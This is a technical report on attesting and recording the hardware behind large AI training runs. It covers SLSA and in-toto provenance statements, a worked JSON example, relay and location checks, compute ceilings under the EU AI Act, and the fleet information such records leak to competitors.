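Every level above L0 requires a hosted build platform. This can be a company's internal build system, so a developer's own training service might qualify if research teams submit jobs to it. Logging in to a team's own servers and starting the job by hand would probably not qualify. SLSA may later extend the track to bare-metal environments, where builds run without a VM.

Even L3 would leave the hospital group with gaps, because it relies on the platform's control software being trustworthy, and in this case that software belongs to the seller. L3 also doesn't cover physical attacks and has no requirements for GPUs, switches or network cards. SLSA is considering an L4 in which hardware would check the software's integrity during the build, and that check would matter a great deal for a 90-day job.

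The draft's last section, "Considerations for Distributed Builds", contains only the word "TODO". In the draft's model, the platform boots an environment, assigns a build to it and runs the build there. In the example run, however, a standby node joins a build that may already have been running for 40 days. The draft doesn't specify whether each node needs its own binding to the build ID, whether one statement can cover them all, or what happens to earlier work if a new node fails its check. With one binding per admission, the example run would need at least 2,388 bindings, one for each of the 2,048 original nodes and 340 replacements.

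A proposed rewrite of SLSA's *Build Environment track*, previewed in April 2026, drops the heading on distributed builds without adding rules for them. Two of its other changes would help a training run. One is an admission step, in which the control software checks a freshly booted machine before adding it to the pool of available machines. A training coordinator might check its standby machines in much the same way.

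The rewrite would also require the platform, at L3, to include the results of its set-up checks in the build provenance, which would give hardware verification a required place there. It doesn't specify a field for the results, but the hash of a file containing all of them would fit in byproducts. SLSA had not adopted the rewrite in its published draft by early December.

The Build Environment track also leaves the attestation format to implementers, so two developers could both meet L3 and publish records in incompatible formats. SLSA's draft Dependency track, by contrast, defines its own predicate type.

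### Homes outside the SLSA predicate

Several signed statements can refer to the same checkpoint, so hardware details don't all have to fit into one predicate. *Software Supply Chain Attribute Integrity (SCAI)* (Melara, 2022) proposes a format for individual claims. Each claim names an attribute and can add the object it applies to, the conditions under which it holds, and a reference to evidence. A signed report collects the claims about one artifact. In one of the specification's examples, the attribute "ATTESTED HARDWARE" applies to a program that ran inside a protected area of an Intel processor, and the evidence is a reference to the processor's attestation, with a hash.

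SCAI suits node evidence well. Melara argues that existing formats, including SLSA's, don't provide enough evidence for their claims about the supply chain. A SCAI report puts evidence next to the claim it supports, whereas a SLSA statement would put "H100" in one field and the relevant hash in another. SCAI is also SLSA's suggested format for the document that binds a boot quote to a build ID.

Two features of SCAI complicate its use for a cluster. Melara recommends putting claims about the producer in a separate report whose subject is the producer. A subject must have a digest, which a cluster lacks, but the history file could be used as the subject instead. SCAI also lets users choose how to word attributes. The specification lists six ways to describe protection against memory overflows, from "stack protected" to "built with stack canaries". If developers chose their own words for confidential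 mode, buyers would have to match them by hand.

The in-toto framework has an older predicate called a link. According to Xygeni, a software security company, each link records one step, with the step's products as the subject and its inputs as materials. A link also has a free-form environment field for describing where the step ran. A developer could put almost any hardware description there, but a reader would need a separate agreement to interpret it. The in-toto project keeps the link predicate mainly for users of its earlier format and directs others to more specific types such as SLSA provenance.

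CycloneDX, a format for listing the components of software, comes closest to having a topology field. Its description of a workflow can include a runtime topology, which is a graph of the components (including hardware) and services that hosted the work. Each node of the example run could appear as eight GPUs that each depend on four switches, which gives the 32 pairings from the PDI lists. The graph records only that one component depends on another, so it cannot record the number or speed of the links between them. The developer could publish a CycloneDX file describing the wiring and list its hash among the SLSA byproducts.

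Atlas, the Intel Labs proposal by Spoczynski and colleagues, has a wider scope, covering a model's whole production. It links records of the data, code and models at each step. It combines these with attestations from trusted hardware and entries in a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can remove an item unnoticed. This would help the hospital group trace a model from pre-training to later fine-tuning, but Atlas's case studies were small and didn't have to represent thousands of changing nodes.

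A dedicated predicate for training hardware is also possible. The in-toto project invites proposals for new types, and its maintainers vet the ones it publishes. A shared predicate would standardize the names that SCAI leaves open. But most buyers couldn't read it until verification tools supported it, so a developer would still want the main facts in the SLSA statement.

### A statement for the example run

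The statement below uses the standard SLSA fields wherever they fit. It assumes that the run started on 1 June 2026, that a standby node immediately replaced each failed one, and that the developer is a fictional company called Lab. The hashes are shortened, and a real subject would list every file in the checkpoint.

```json
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "weights-0001.bin", "digest": { "sha256": "5d1e..." } }
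  ],
  "predicateType": "https://slsa.dev/provenance/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "https://lab.example/buildtypes/training/v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "configSource": "git+https://lab.example/runs@refs/tags/run-7"
      },
      "internalParameters": {
        "gpuModel": "NVIDIA H100",
        "gpusPerNode": "8",
        "nvswitchesPerNode": "4"
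      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {
          "uri": "git+https://lab.example/runs@refs/tags/run-7",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "e803..." }
        },
        { "name": "training-data-list", "digest": { "sha256": "16bc..." } },
        { "name": "node-vm-image", "digest": { "sha256": "a97f..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {
        "id": "https://lab.example/builders/confidential-training/v1",
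        "version": { "coordinator": "2.4.0" },
        "builderDependencies": [
          { "name": "coordinator-image", "digest": { "sha256": "38d2..." } },
          { "name": "firmware-reference-values", "digest": { "sha256": "f06a..." } },
          { "name": "certificate-status-responses", "digest": { "sha256": "72e9..." } }
        ]
      },
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-7-4b0c92e6",
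        "startedOn": "2026-06-01T00:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-08-30T00:00:00Z",
        "lab_hardware": {
          "minAttestedGpus": 16384,
          "maxAttestedGpus": 16384,
          "distinctGpus": 17184,
          "gpuHours": 35389440
        }
      },
      "byproducts": [
        {
          "name": "inventory-history.json",
          "digest": { "sha256": "c41d..." },
          "mediaType": "application/json",
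          "annotations": { "intervalCount": 341 }
        },
        { "name": "rank-tables.json", "digest": { "sha256": "0b95..." } },
        { "name": "network-map.json", "digest": { "sha256": "d7a3..." } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

SLSA and in-toto define most of the keys. The following are inventions for this example:

| Invented key | Where a reader would find its meaning |
|---|---|
| configSource | Documentation of the build type |
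| gpuModel, gpusPerNode, nvswitchesPerNode | Documentation of the build type |
| coordinator | Documentation of the builder, which names the components in the version map |
| lab_hardware and the four keys inside it | Documentation of the builder, as an extension field |
| intervalCount | Documentation of the builder, as an annotation on the history file |

The parameter names don't need the "lab_" prefix because SLSA lets each build type define its own parameters. The counts are in an extension under metadata because they describe what happened during the run. The interval count is next to the history file so an auditor can check the count as soon as the file arrives.

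Standard verification would use little of the hardware information. The hospital group's software checks the signature, compares the checkpoint's hashes with the subject, confirms the predicate type, and looks up the builder and its key. It then compares the build type and configuration source with the values it expects. It would ignore lab_hardware unless the hospital group wrote a rule for it, and it wouldn't download the history file.

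The auditor has to do the remaining checks, starting by hashing the history file and comparing the result with the byproduct entry. The auditor can then count the 341 records and follow the chain of hashes to the final checkpoint. Checking the count of 17,184 distinct GPUs requires the full device lists, which the developer might provide only under a confidentiality agreement.

The device lists also cover part of the wiring because they include hashes of the GPUs' version 3.0 tokens. To commit to the switches' own lists as well, the developer would need the larger tree that includes NVSwitches and VMs. The rank tables and network map have separate entries because no device signs them.

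The developer should finish the history file before signing the statement. SLSA advises against replacing a published attestation with a different one for the same artifact, and recommends a new release instead. If the coordinator had miscounted the distinct GPUs, quietly replacing the statement to correct the number would go against that advice, and any buyer who had kept the first statement could compare the two versions.

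## What the hardware records prove about a run

A hospital group reading the worked statement will probably conclude that the checkpoint it bought was trained in the data centre the developer promised, on the 17,184 GPUs counted in the statement and no others. Chips signed some of the evidence for that conclusion and the coordinator signed more, but part of it still depends on trusting the developer.

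### Genuine devices with known firmware

The records are strongest as evidence that the devices are genuine. If a node passes the usual checks on its signatures, measurements and random number, there is good evidence that it started with approved software on genuine hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends partly on how current the reference values are.

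An auditor in 2029 could repeat the checks on signatures and measurements from the archive, but not the check on freshness. The coordinator chose the random numbers, so the auditor has to trust that the coordinator's software chose them unpredictably and at the stated times. The coordinator could reduce the need for this trust by including a public value that nobody could have known in advance, such as that day's output from a public randomness service. A report containing that value must have been made after the value was generated.

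Matching firmware hashes show only that a GPU ran firmware NVIDIA accepted at the time. NVIDIA may still find a flaw in that firmware later.

Both claims assume that the signing keys never left their chips. Physical attacks have compromised the attestation keys of some recent processors, so a signature is weaker evidence when someone with physical access to the machine has a reason to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation, which protects customers who share a cloud, and attestation that could withstand a state with physical access to the machines. A developer that owns its cluster has that access, though probably not a state's resources.

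### How many devices answered, and when

If no key has been extracted from its chip, 16,384 valid reports under different device identity certificates show that at least 16,384 GPUs responded. This is a lower bound on the hardware the developer could use at the time. The reports don't show that the developer owned the GPUs or that the GPUs were in use, because rented and idle GPUs can sign reports too.

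To show that the GPUs were all available at the same time, the coordinator can challenge every node within the same minute. A developer claiming 8,192 GPUs could not then attest half the cluster in the morning and borrow the other half in the afternoon. But it could still rent the missing GPUs for the day of admission. Repeating the challenge every 72 minutes would make this much more expensive, since the developer would have to keep the rented GPUs or show a smaller cluster. The coordinator should vary the times, because a developer who knew the schedule could move GPUs to other work between checks.

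Even simultaneous answers don't show that the devices were in one place. The PDI lists cover the wiring inside each node but don't rule out a relay to genuine hardware elsewhere.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a way to detect relaying by testing whether two protected programs run on the same machine. The first program receives the verifier's random number and asks a helper on the machine for evidence. The second program, on the helper's side, encrypts the number with a key it derives from the hardware, and the first program tries to decrypt it with its own derived key. The keys match if both programs are on the same machine, but if the helper passed the request to another machine, they differ and decryption fails.

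That test covers the host but not the GPUs attached to it. For the GPUs, Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on the encrypted session that the VM and GPU set up when the VM starts, which ties their later traffic to the attested GPU. If a host relayed only the attestation, the VM would have no working session with the distant GPU. If it relayed all the traffic, the distant GPU would do the training, though probably too slowly to be worthwhile. Relaying therefore threatens claims about location more than claims about how many GPUs were used.

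### Tying the devices to the checkpoint

To connect the hardware to the weights, the software that the processor measured must run the training, hash the resulting checkpoint and have the processor sign the hash. PAL*M, the single-GPU prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues, does this.

The person requesting a training job supplies a challenge and names the model architecture, the data and the settings. Software inside the confidential VM loads these inputs, hashes them, trains the model and hashes the result. The quote includes these hashes and a hash of the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model. An operator could start a different VM image with software that misreports the inputs, but this would change the launch measurement in the quote.

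Large datasets make this harder. They often don't fit in the VM's memory, so the VM reads them from a disk that the operator controls, and the operator could change a record after the VM had hashed the file. The prototype avoids this by hashing each record at the moment it reads it. But training usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for every order. The prototype therefore uses a multiset hash, which turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together:

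dataset hash = h(record 1 ‖ 1) × h(record 2 ‖ 2) × … (mod *q*)

Here h turns its input into a number, and *q* is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so each record is followed by its position. This prevents an operator from supplying record 7 when the training software asked for record 3, because the substitution would change the product.

The cost depends mostly on how much computing each record needs. The table gives the extra time as a share of the total.

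| Operation | Data in protected memory | Data read from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.014% | 5.61% |
| Fine-tuning three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.10–0.19% | 1.40–2.27% |
| Testing the same three models on a multiple-choice benchmark | 0.93–2.46% | 7.69–11.24% |
| Preparing a dataset | 0.44% | 37.64% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of under 11 per cent for common operations, but they measured 11.24 per cent for one benchmark test and 11.39 per cent for a chat session. The training figures are more important for a provenance record. Hashing a record from disk took about 2.4 milliseconds regardless of the model, while the computing time per record rose from 43 milliseconds for GPT-2 to 311 for fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model. The relative overhead should therefore shrink further for larger models. These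 figures exclude the overhead of the confidential VM itself, because the comparison runs also used one.

The security analysis excludes physical attacks, including swapping the GPU, and leaves distributed training to future work. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each node could prove what it did with its own share of the data, and that multiplying the nodes' dataset hashes would give the hash of the whole dataset. They leave open how to verify so many proofs and what happens if some nodes are corrupt.

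The nodes in the example run compute each checkpoint together. For an auditor to follow a signed chain from the starting weights to the files the hospital group received, each node's training software would have to sign the hash of its part of every saved checkpoint, together with the step number, the hash of the data it read and the hash of the previous checkpoint. It would also have to refuse messages from any machine without an admitted node key. Without these measures, the coordinator's interval records contain whatever checkpoint hashes the training software reported.

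The claim that the GPUs did nothing else is harder to support. In protected mode one VM has all eight GPUs in a node, so a second VM can't use them. But if engineers can log in to that VM and start programs, the launch measurement won't show what they ran. An image that runs only approved training code would close most of this gap, although engineers change the code so often that someone would have to approve new versions throughout the run. The approved code could also train a second, smaller model alongside the main one, and an auditor would discover this only by reading the code.

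### Recomputing a sample of the steps

Another way to check the computation is to repeat some of it. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes this for training with differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person's record. Ordinary GPUs do the training, and a protected environment recomputes randomly selected steps. If a result differs by more than a set tolerance, the protected environment stops the run. Otherwise, it certifies the final model.

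The chance of catching a cheat depends on how often the trainer cheats. If the checker repeats a fraction *p* of the steps and the trainer falsified *k* of them, with each error large enough to notice, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Checking 1 per cent of steps gives a 95 per cent chance of catching a trainer who falsified 300 steps, but only a 1 per cent chance of catching one who falsified a single step. This works well against a contractor who skips steps to save money, but poorly against someone who inserts one malicious update. Repeating 1 per cent of the example run would also take a lot of compute, about 354,000 GPU-hours.

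*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses no hardware key. The trainer's software keeps a signed chain of records, one per update, each with compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. A random sample of updates is then replayed to check that they follow the declared procedure. For a model with two billion parameters, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with an obfuscated signing program. This is a strong assumption when the trainer controls the whole machine, and the node's confidential VM could be a better place to run the program.

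Replays also need intact copies of the intermediate states. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a quick way to check that a stored state is intact. The GPUs hash many chunks of the state in parallel, and the CPU hashes the results together. Any later change to the state would produce a different final hash.

None of these methods identifies the hardware. A step that an H100 computed in the promised data centre could pass a replay just as easily if the developer had computed it elsewhere. The hospital group would need replays to check the training procedure, and attestation to check which machines handled its records and how they were protected.

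### Hardware left off the list

The record contains no evidence of a device that never attested. If the developer used 24,576 GPUs but registered only 16,384, every signature would still verify and every hash tree would have a correct root. The sorted list can prove that a particular GPU isn't on it, but that GPU could still have been used in the training.

Measured training code can reject messages from machines outside the list during the run, but other hardware could still contribute before it starts. The developer might begin with weights it trained elsewhere, so the record should include the hash of the starting weights and, for a model trained from scratch, the random seed that generated them. An auditor could then regenerate the weights and compare them. The developer might also train on text that another model wrote on other machines. The hash of the training data could be used to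 verify which text was used, but not what computing went into producing it.

### A check on declared training compute

The number of GPUs and the length of the run set a ceiling on the amount of computation they could have done. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, without shortcuts for sparse data, is 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations per second. For 16,384 of them over the 54 days of Meta's interruption log:

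16,384 × 54 × 86,400 s × 989 × 10¹² per second ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Real training spends much of its time moving data and waiting. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is about 3.0 × 10²⁵.

Meta declared 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest Llama 3 model. This is less than the GPUs could have performed at full utilisation during the logged period, but more than they would have performed at 40 per cent. The excess does not indicate hidden hardware, because the log covered only part of the training. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same GPUs would have needed about 68 days to perform the declared operations. The hardware record can be checked against the declared figure only if both cover the same period.

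In the European Union, regulators can ask for such a figure under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which requires most providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Annex XI doesn't require device identities or attestation. The shorter list in Annex XII, for companies that build the model into their own products, leaves out training compute, so the hospital group might have to obtain the figure through its contract.

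The figure has legal consequences. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, the example cluster would pass that point in about 18 days. Over the full 90 days its ceiling is 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations, and a regulator could compare declared figures with it:

| Declared training compute | Share of the ceiling | Likely reading |
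|---|---|---|
| 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 159% | Impossible on the listed GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic |
| 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Plausible |
| 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 7% | Possible, but a strange way to use such an expensive cluster |

A figure above the ceiling could mean that the run used other hardware, that the developer made a mistake, or that the run used 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's peak speed. The record should therefore include the number format.

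A regulator would worry about the lowest figure because it falls just below the threshold. But a developer willing to declare that figure falsely could also shorten the device list. If the list showed 366 nodes instead of 2,048, the same declaration would imply 40 per cent utilisation, which would look ordinary.

Estimating the computation from the model's size and training data can help check the hardware records. A common approximation for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) in training. For Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure Meta declared. If the estimate for a model were far above what the listed GPUs could do, a regulator would have good reason to suspect that some hardware was left off the list. To avoid this, the developer would also have to understate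 the amount of training data, and a signed dataset hash would make that riskier.

The records of one run may still cover only part of the training compute that counts under the Act. The Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, which may have taken place on other machines and at other times.

### Where the machines stood

Attestation identifies the software a machine runs, but not where the machine is. *Mind the Gap*, an essay from the Ethereum infrastructure company Flashbots, gives an example close to the hospital group's, in which health institutes jointly train a model on patient data that must stay in one jurisdiction. Location also affects how reliable the other claims are, because keys are safer in a building where people with a motive to attack them can't reach the machines.

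Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines two roots of trust. One is the processor manufacturer, as in ordinary attestation. The other is the data-centre operator, which certifies the TPM in each server. On a rented physical server, the process works like this:

1. As the server starts, the processor measures the host software, including the hypervisor and a virtual TPM, and records the hashes in the physical TPM.
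2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those hashes have the approved values.
3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its own attestation report.
4. The verifier checks the evidence from both roots, the random numbers, and the boot measurements that appear in both.

Suppose an attacker runs the VM on a machine at home and relays the TPM requests to a real cloud server. The VM's report would contain the hash of the wrong key, so the verifier would reject it. The boot measurements alone couldn't expose this attack, because they match on any two servers with the same software. The operator's certificate identifies the server. Rezabek and colleagues prove that the design withstands an attacker who controls all the host's software, assuming that the chips are genuine and nobody physically tampers with them.

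A prototype on Google Cloud with Intel processors took about 0.55 seconds to get a signed statement from a physical TPM and 0.3 seconds from a virtual one. The whole process would take an estimated 0.6 seconds, adding almost no time to a node's admission. Availability is a bigger obstacle. Of five cloud providers surveyed, only Google fully supported both the physical-server version and a simpler one in which the provider manages the host. AMD's processors also lack the run-time measurements the design uses.

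The scheme relies on the data-centre operator being a disinterested party with a reputation to protect. This is a reasonable assumption if the developer rents its cluster, but a developer that owns the data centre is both the seller and the owner of the second root of trust.

Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a simpler check for Intel-based confidential VMs. A verifier takes the PPID from the certificate that comes with the quote and looks it up in a public registry, which returns a zone and the time when Google last provisioned the host's attestation certificates. Google also puts a hash of the VM's project number, zone and instance ID in the quote, so a customer can't present another VM's quote as its own. Flashbots has added the lookup to its verification software but says it would prefer a method that any hosting company could adopt.

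The answer may be too coarse for the hospital group, because the zone in Google's sample record is "us-central1", which names a whole region rather than one data centre. The sample also has no signature, so an auditor who later received a copy from the developer couldn't tell whether someone had edited it. The coordinator should do the lookup itself when it admits a node and include the response in the records it signs.

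Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are closer to what Flashbots wants. A server's owner signs a statement that a platform identifier belongs to it, and a verifier checks for the same identifier in the attestation evidence. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) extends the idea to AMD and Arm processors, using ordinary certificates that any organisation can issue. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. Sakurai presents this speed, and not needing a TPM, as advantages over DCEA. But neither ownership scheme checks the state of the host's software, which the physical-server version of DCEA measures.

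All these methods depend on the operator keeping its inventory up to date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* that someone could take an endorsed server out of the building, and it would still pass until the endorsement expired or the operator updated its records. Repeating the lookup during a 90-day run would catch a removal only after the operator had recorded it.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies that mostly work on blockchains and privacy, tries to avoid relying on a single operator. Its members inspect servers together and record the servers' hardware identifiers in a shared registry. zkVerify (2025), a member, reports that the first ceremony attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, with random challenges and live checks of the quotes. zkVerify says anyone can inspect the registry.

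*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, is more sceptical. It reports that only the human-witness level of the scheme works so far, that the public log has no query interface, and that checking processors one by one doesn't scale. The essay still welcomes the registry as the first attempt at custody evidence that doesn't depend on one operator's certificates. The objection about scale looks decisive for the example run. At five machines per ceremony, the alliance would need 410 ceremonies to cover the original 2,048 nodes, and more whenever a new server joined.

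## What the hardware records disclose about a developer's fleet

The developer in the example run sends its provenance statement to the hospital group, and probably to every other buyer of the checkpoint. Any recipient can pass it on. The developer should therefore expect competitors to read the statement and compare it with earlier ones.

### One statement and its readers

The worked statement gives the GPU model, the number of GPUs, the start and end dates, the coordinator's version and the service that ran the job, but it doesn't identify any device. A competitor can use these details to estimate what the model cost. At an assumed $2 each, 35.4 million GPU-hours come to about $71 million. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so the cluster needed up to 11.5 megawatts for its GPUs alone, which rules out many smaller data centres. The dates also show when the cluster became free for the next model.

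If the developer rents its cluster, other cloud providers will care more about the cluster's reliability. The statement reports 341 membership intervals, which means 340 changes in 90 days, or about 1.8 a day per 1,000 servers. The count is meant for the auditor, but a rival provider's sales staff could quote it to customers.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues warn in the privacy considerations of *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) that attackers can target a device more effectively if they know it runs vulnerable firmware. Attackers who need physical access also want to know which building the hardware is in. A separate builder.id for each data centre would help the hospital group, but it would also help these attackers.

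To check a training run against an export limit, an authority might need only a statement of the GPU model, the count, the provider and the customer, without device identities. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires overseas data centres to have a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies with headquarters in China. An H100 scores about 15,800 on the scale that US export rules normally use. If the new rule uses the same scale, the limit is about 760 H100s, or 95 nodes, and the example run would exceed it more than twentyfold.

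The public can use a signed count mainly to check what a company says about the size or energy use of its training runs.

### Joining statements on a device identifier

Readers can learn much more if the records contain a stable identifier for each device. The hash of a GPU's device identity certificate, for example, stays the same for the life of the chip. If every developer published the sorted device lists behind its interval records, including these hashes, anyone could compare two lists and find the GPUs they share.

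If the same 3,000 GPUs appear in one developer's list in March and another's in September, the two firms probably rent from the same provider. A rival provider could work out roughly when a large customer left and who took over its servers. The overlap could also mean that one firm trained a model for the other, an arrangement both may have wanted to keep private.

Successive lists of a developer's training GPUs suggest how quickly it replaces its hardware. If only a tenth of last year's GPUs reappear this year, a competitor may conclude that the developer has bought newer equipment. But developers also move GPUs from training to serving customers, and training records don't show whether a missing GPU was moved or scrapped.

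With a list for every interval, a reader could follow individual machines. In the example run, 100 of the 340 admissions after the start were of new nodes, and the other 240 were of nodes that had left and come back. The lists would show which nodes came back, how long each was away and whether it failed again. Over several runs, a competitor could compile a failure history of the whole fleet.

A developer that withheld GPU certificates but published each host's PPID would be just as easy to track, and for hosts in Google's cloud, anyone could also look up the region in Google's public registry.

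### Estimating the size of the fleet

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, putting them back and counting the tags in a second catch. The method is called capture and recapture, and a competitor can apply it to two device lists:

estimated fleet = (GPUs in run 1 × GPUs in run 2) ÷ GPUs in both runs

If two runs of 16,384 GPUs share 4,096 devices, this gives:

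16,384 × 16,384 ÷ 4,096 = 65,536

A quarter of the second run's GPUs were also used in the first. If the second run's GPUs are a fair sample of the fleet, the first run used a quarter of the fleet, so the fleet has four times as many GPUs as the first run.

The sample is fair if the scheduler picked at random, without favouring or avoiding the GPUs from the first run. Schedulers assign whole nodes, so the second run is a sample of 2,048 nodes rather than 16,384 independent GPUs. Even if the sample is fair, chance leaves a 95 per cent range of about 61,500 to 70,100 GPUs for the fleet's size, which is precise enough to be very useful to a competitor.

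But operators of large clusters have good reasons not to assign servers at random. Connections between distant servers are often slower, as they were in Meta's cluster, so a job runs better when its servers are close together. Some developers will pin each job to one cluster, which ruins the estimate. In every row below, the developer really has 65,536 GPUs.

| How the developer assigns the two runs | GPUs in both runs | Estimated fleet |
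|---|---|---|
| At random across the fleet | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Both pinned to the same cluster | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Pinned to clusters that half overlap | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| Pinned to separate clusters | 0 | No estimate, because the formula divides by zero |

A developer that wanted to look small could do all its published training on one cluster.

The fleet can also change between the runs. If the developer only adds GPUs, the formula gives the size of the fleet at the second run. If it only retires them, at random, the formula gives the size at the first. If it does both, the estimate is too high for either date. For example, if a developer replaced half of its 65,536 GPUs, the fleet would stay the same size. But the expected overlap would halve to 2,048, because only half of the first run's GPUs would remain, and the estimate would double to 131,072.

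Two lists of 16,384 GPUs with 4,096 in common contain 28,672 different GPUs, so the developer must have had access to at least that many over the period, regardless of how the scheduler assigned them. Further lists can raise this minimum but not lower it. The count includes any rented GPUs, and the developer may no longer have had some of the older ones when the newer ones arrived.

### Why a plain hash doesn't hide a device

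Publishing a hash of each identifier instead of the identifier itself would not prevent this. The same input always gives the same hash, so the 4,096 shared GPUs would appear as 4,096 matching hashes. A competitor can calculate the fleet estimate from those matches without knowing the original identifiers.

Some hashes are also easy to reverse by guessing. NVIDIA's documentation shows a 13-digit GPU serial number, which allows ten trillion possibilities. A gaming GPU can compute more than ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so it could try them all in about 17 minutes. The ten-digit serial number in Poirier and colleagues' draft format would take about a second. Real serial numbers usually follow a pattern, which shortens the search further.

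Nobody can guess a 48-digit UEID or a whole device certificate this way. But anyone who has already seen a GPU's certificate can hash it and search for the hash. This includes NVIDIA, the cloud provider, and any earlier tenant who attested the GPU. A competitor could collect certificates by renting servers from the same provider for an hour at a time. At $2 per GPU-hour, an hour on each of 16,384 GPUs would cost about $33,000, although the provider might keep assigning the same servers.

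File hashes can have the same weakness. The worked statement includes the hash of a file containing the firmware values the coordinator accepted. NVIDIA publishes those values for each driver and firmware version, so an attacker who knew the file's format could build a file for each likely combination and see which hash matched.

The inventory commitment discloses less. Each leaf of the hash tree includes the hashes of a freshly generated node key and of the evidence, which outsiders can't guess, so two runs on the same GPUs have different roots. If the leaves contained only certificate hashes, two runs pinned to one cluster would have identical roots, and anyone comparing the statements would notice. This protection ends for any entry the developer shows someone, because the entry contains the plain certificate hash. An auditor who worked for two developers could compare the entries each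 had shown.

A developer can't withdraw a device list after publishing it in a transparency log like the one Atlas uses. A list that means little to outsiders in 2026 could become readable in 2029 if someone leaks a cloud provider's inventory. The buyer of a second-hand H100 could also hash its certificate and find out which models it had helped train. Logging only the history file's hash avoids most of this exposure, because the developer still controls who receives the file and the device lists behind it.

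### What the verifier learns before publication

The device identities reach other companies long before the developer publishes anything. If the example run uses NVIDIA's remote attestation service, NVIDIA receives evidence for 16,384 GPUs on the first day and could work out the cluster's size from its request logs. If the nodes also use the service for their checks every 72 minutes, NVIDIA receives about 29.5 million GPU reports over 90 days and could see when each node left the cluster. If the requests go through Intel's service, Intel sees them too.

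A developer can run the verifier itself and keep the reports, but the verifier must still send queries to check whether the certificates have been revoked. According to NVIDIA's list of claims, a version 3.0 token records whether the random number in each status response matched the one in the request, for every certificate in the GPU's chain. An old response would fail this test, so each full verification produces new queries. Each query has to identify a certificate, and one certificate in the chain belongs to a single GPU. Whoever answers that certificate's query can therefore learn the GPU's identity, the time of the query and the network address it came from.

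The attestation standard *EAT* (RFC 9711; Lundblade, 2025) treats UEIDs, location, the boot seed (a random value that changes at each start) and replay protection as separate privacy topics. UEIDs are a concern because anyone who receives two tokens from one device can tell that they came from the same device. This helps an auditor who wants to recognise the same GPU in March and May, but it is just as useful to a competitor.

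The IETF's *RATS Privacy Framework*, a June 2026 draft, argues that these standards leave gaps. It notes that RFC 9334 mentions only in passing that a verifier should authenticate itself, and that RFC 9711 provides a way to encrypt evidence. The draft proposes a consistent way to protect both sensitive claims and the conclusions someone could draw from them. A fleet estimate is such a conclusion, since no single device entry gives the fleet's size. However, the draft borrows its terms from an older standard that defines identity by a person's attributes, while a developer mostly wants to protect a trade secret.

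### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA can learn more from Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. On each server, the customer installs an agent, a small background program that sends data to a service NVIDIA runs. Before the release, NVIDIA described the software as opt-in and read-only, and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The released service is free, and NVIDIA published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it sends.

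According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent sends each GPU's UUID, serial number and position on the server's internal bus, along with the driver and VBIOS versions. It also sends the server's name, public and private IP addresses, and MAC addresses, which identify network interfaces. NVIDIA says it uses the private address to help group servers on the same internal network and the MAC addresses to map the topology. The developer's provenance statement contains only a hash of the network map, but NVIDIA might be able to reconstruct part of that map from the agent's data.

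The agent also reports clock speeds, memory use and memory errors over time. An analyst could probably use these figures to tell when a long job started, failed and resumed, even though they don't include any training data.

In the example run, each node's confidential VM holds all eight GPUs, so the agent would have to run inside the VM to monitor them. An auditor who examined the VM image could see whether the developer had included the agent. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the run's H100s but can't attest them, because it supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For those two generations, Fleet Intelligence sends signed evidence to NVIDIA's remote attestation service daily or when the customer asks.

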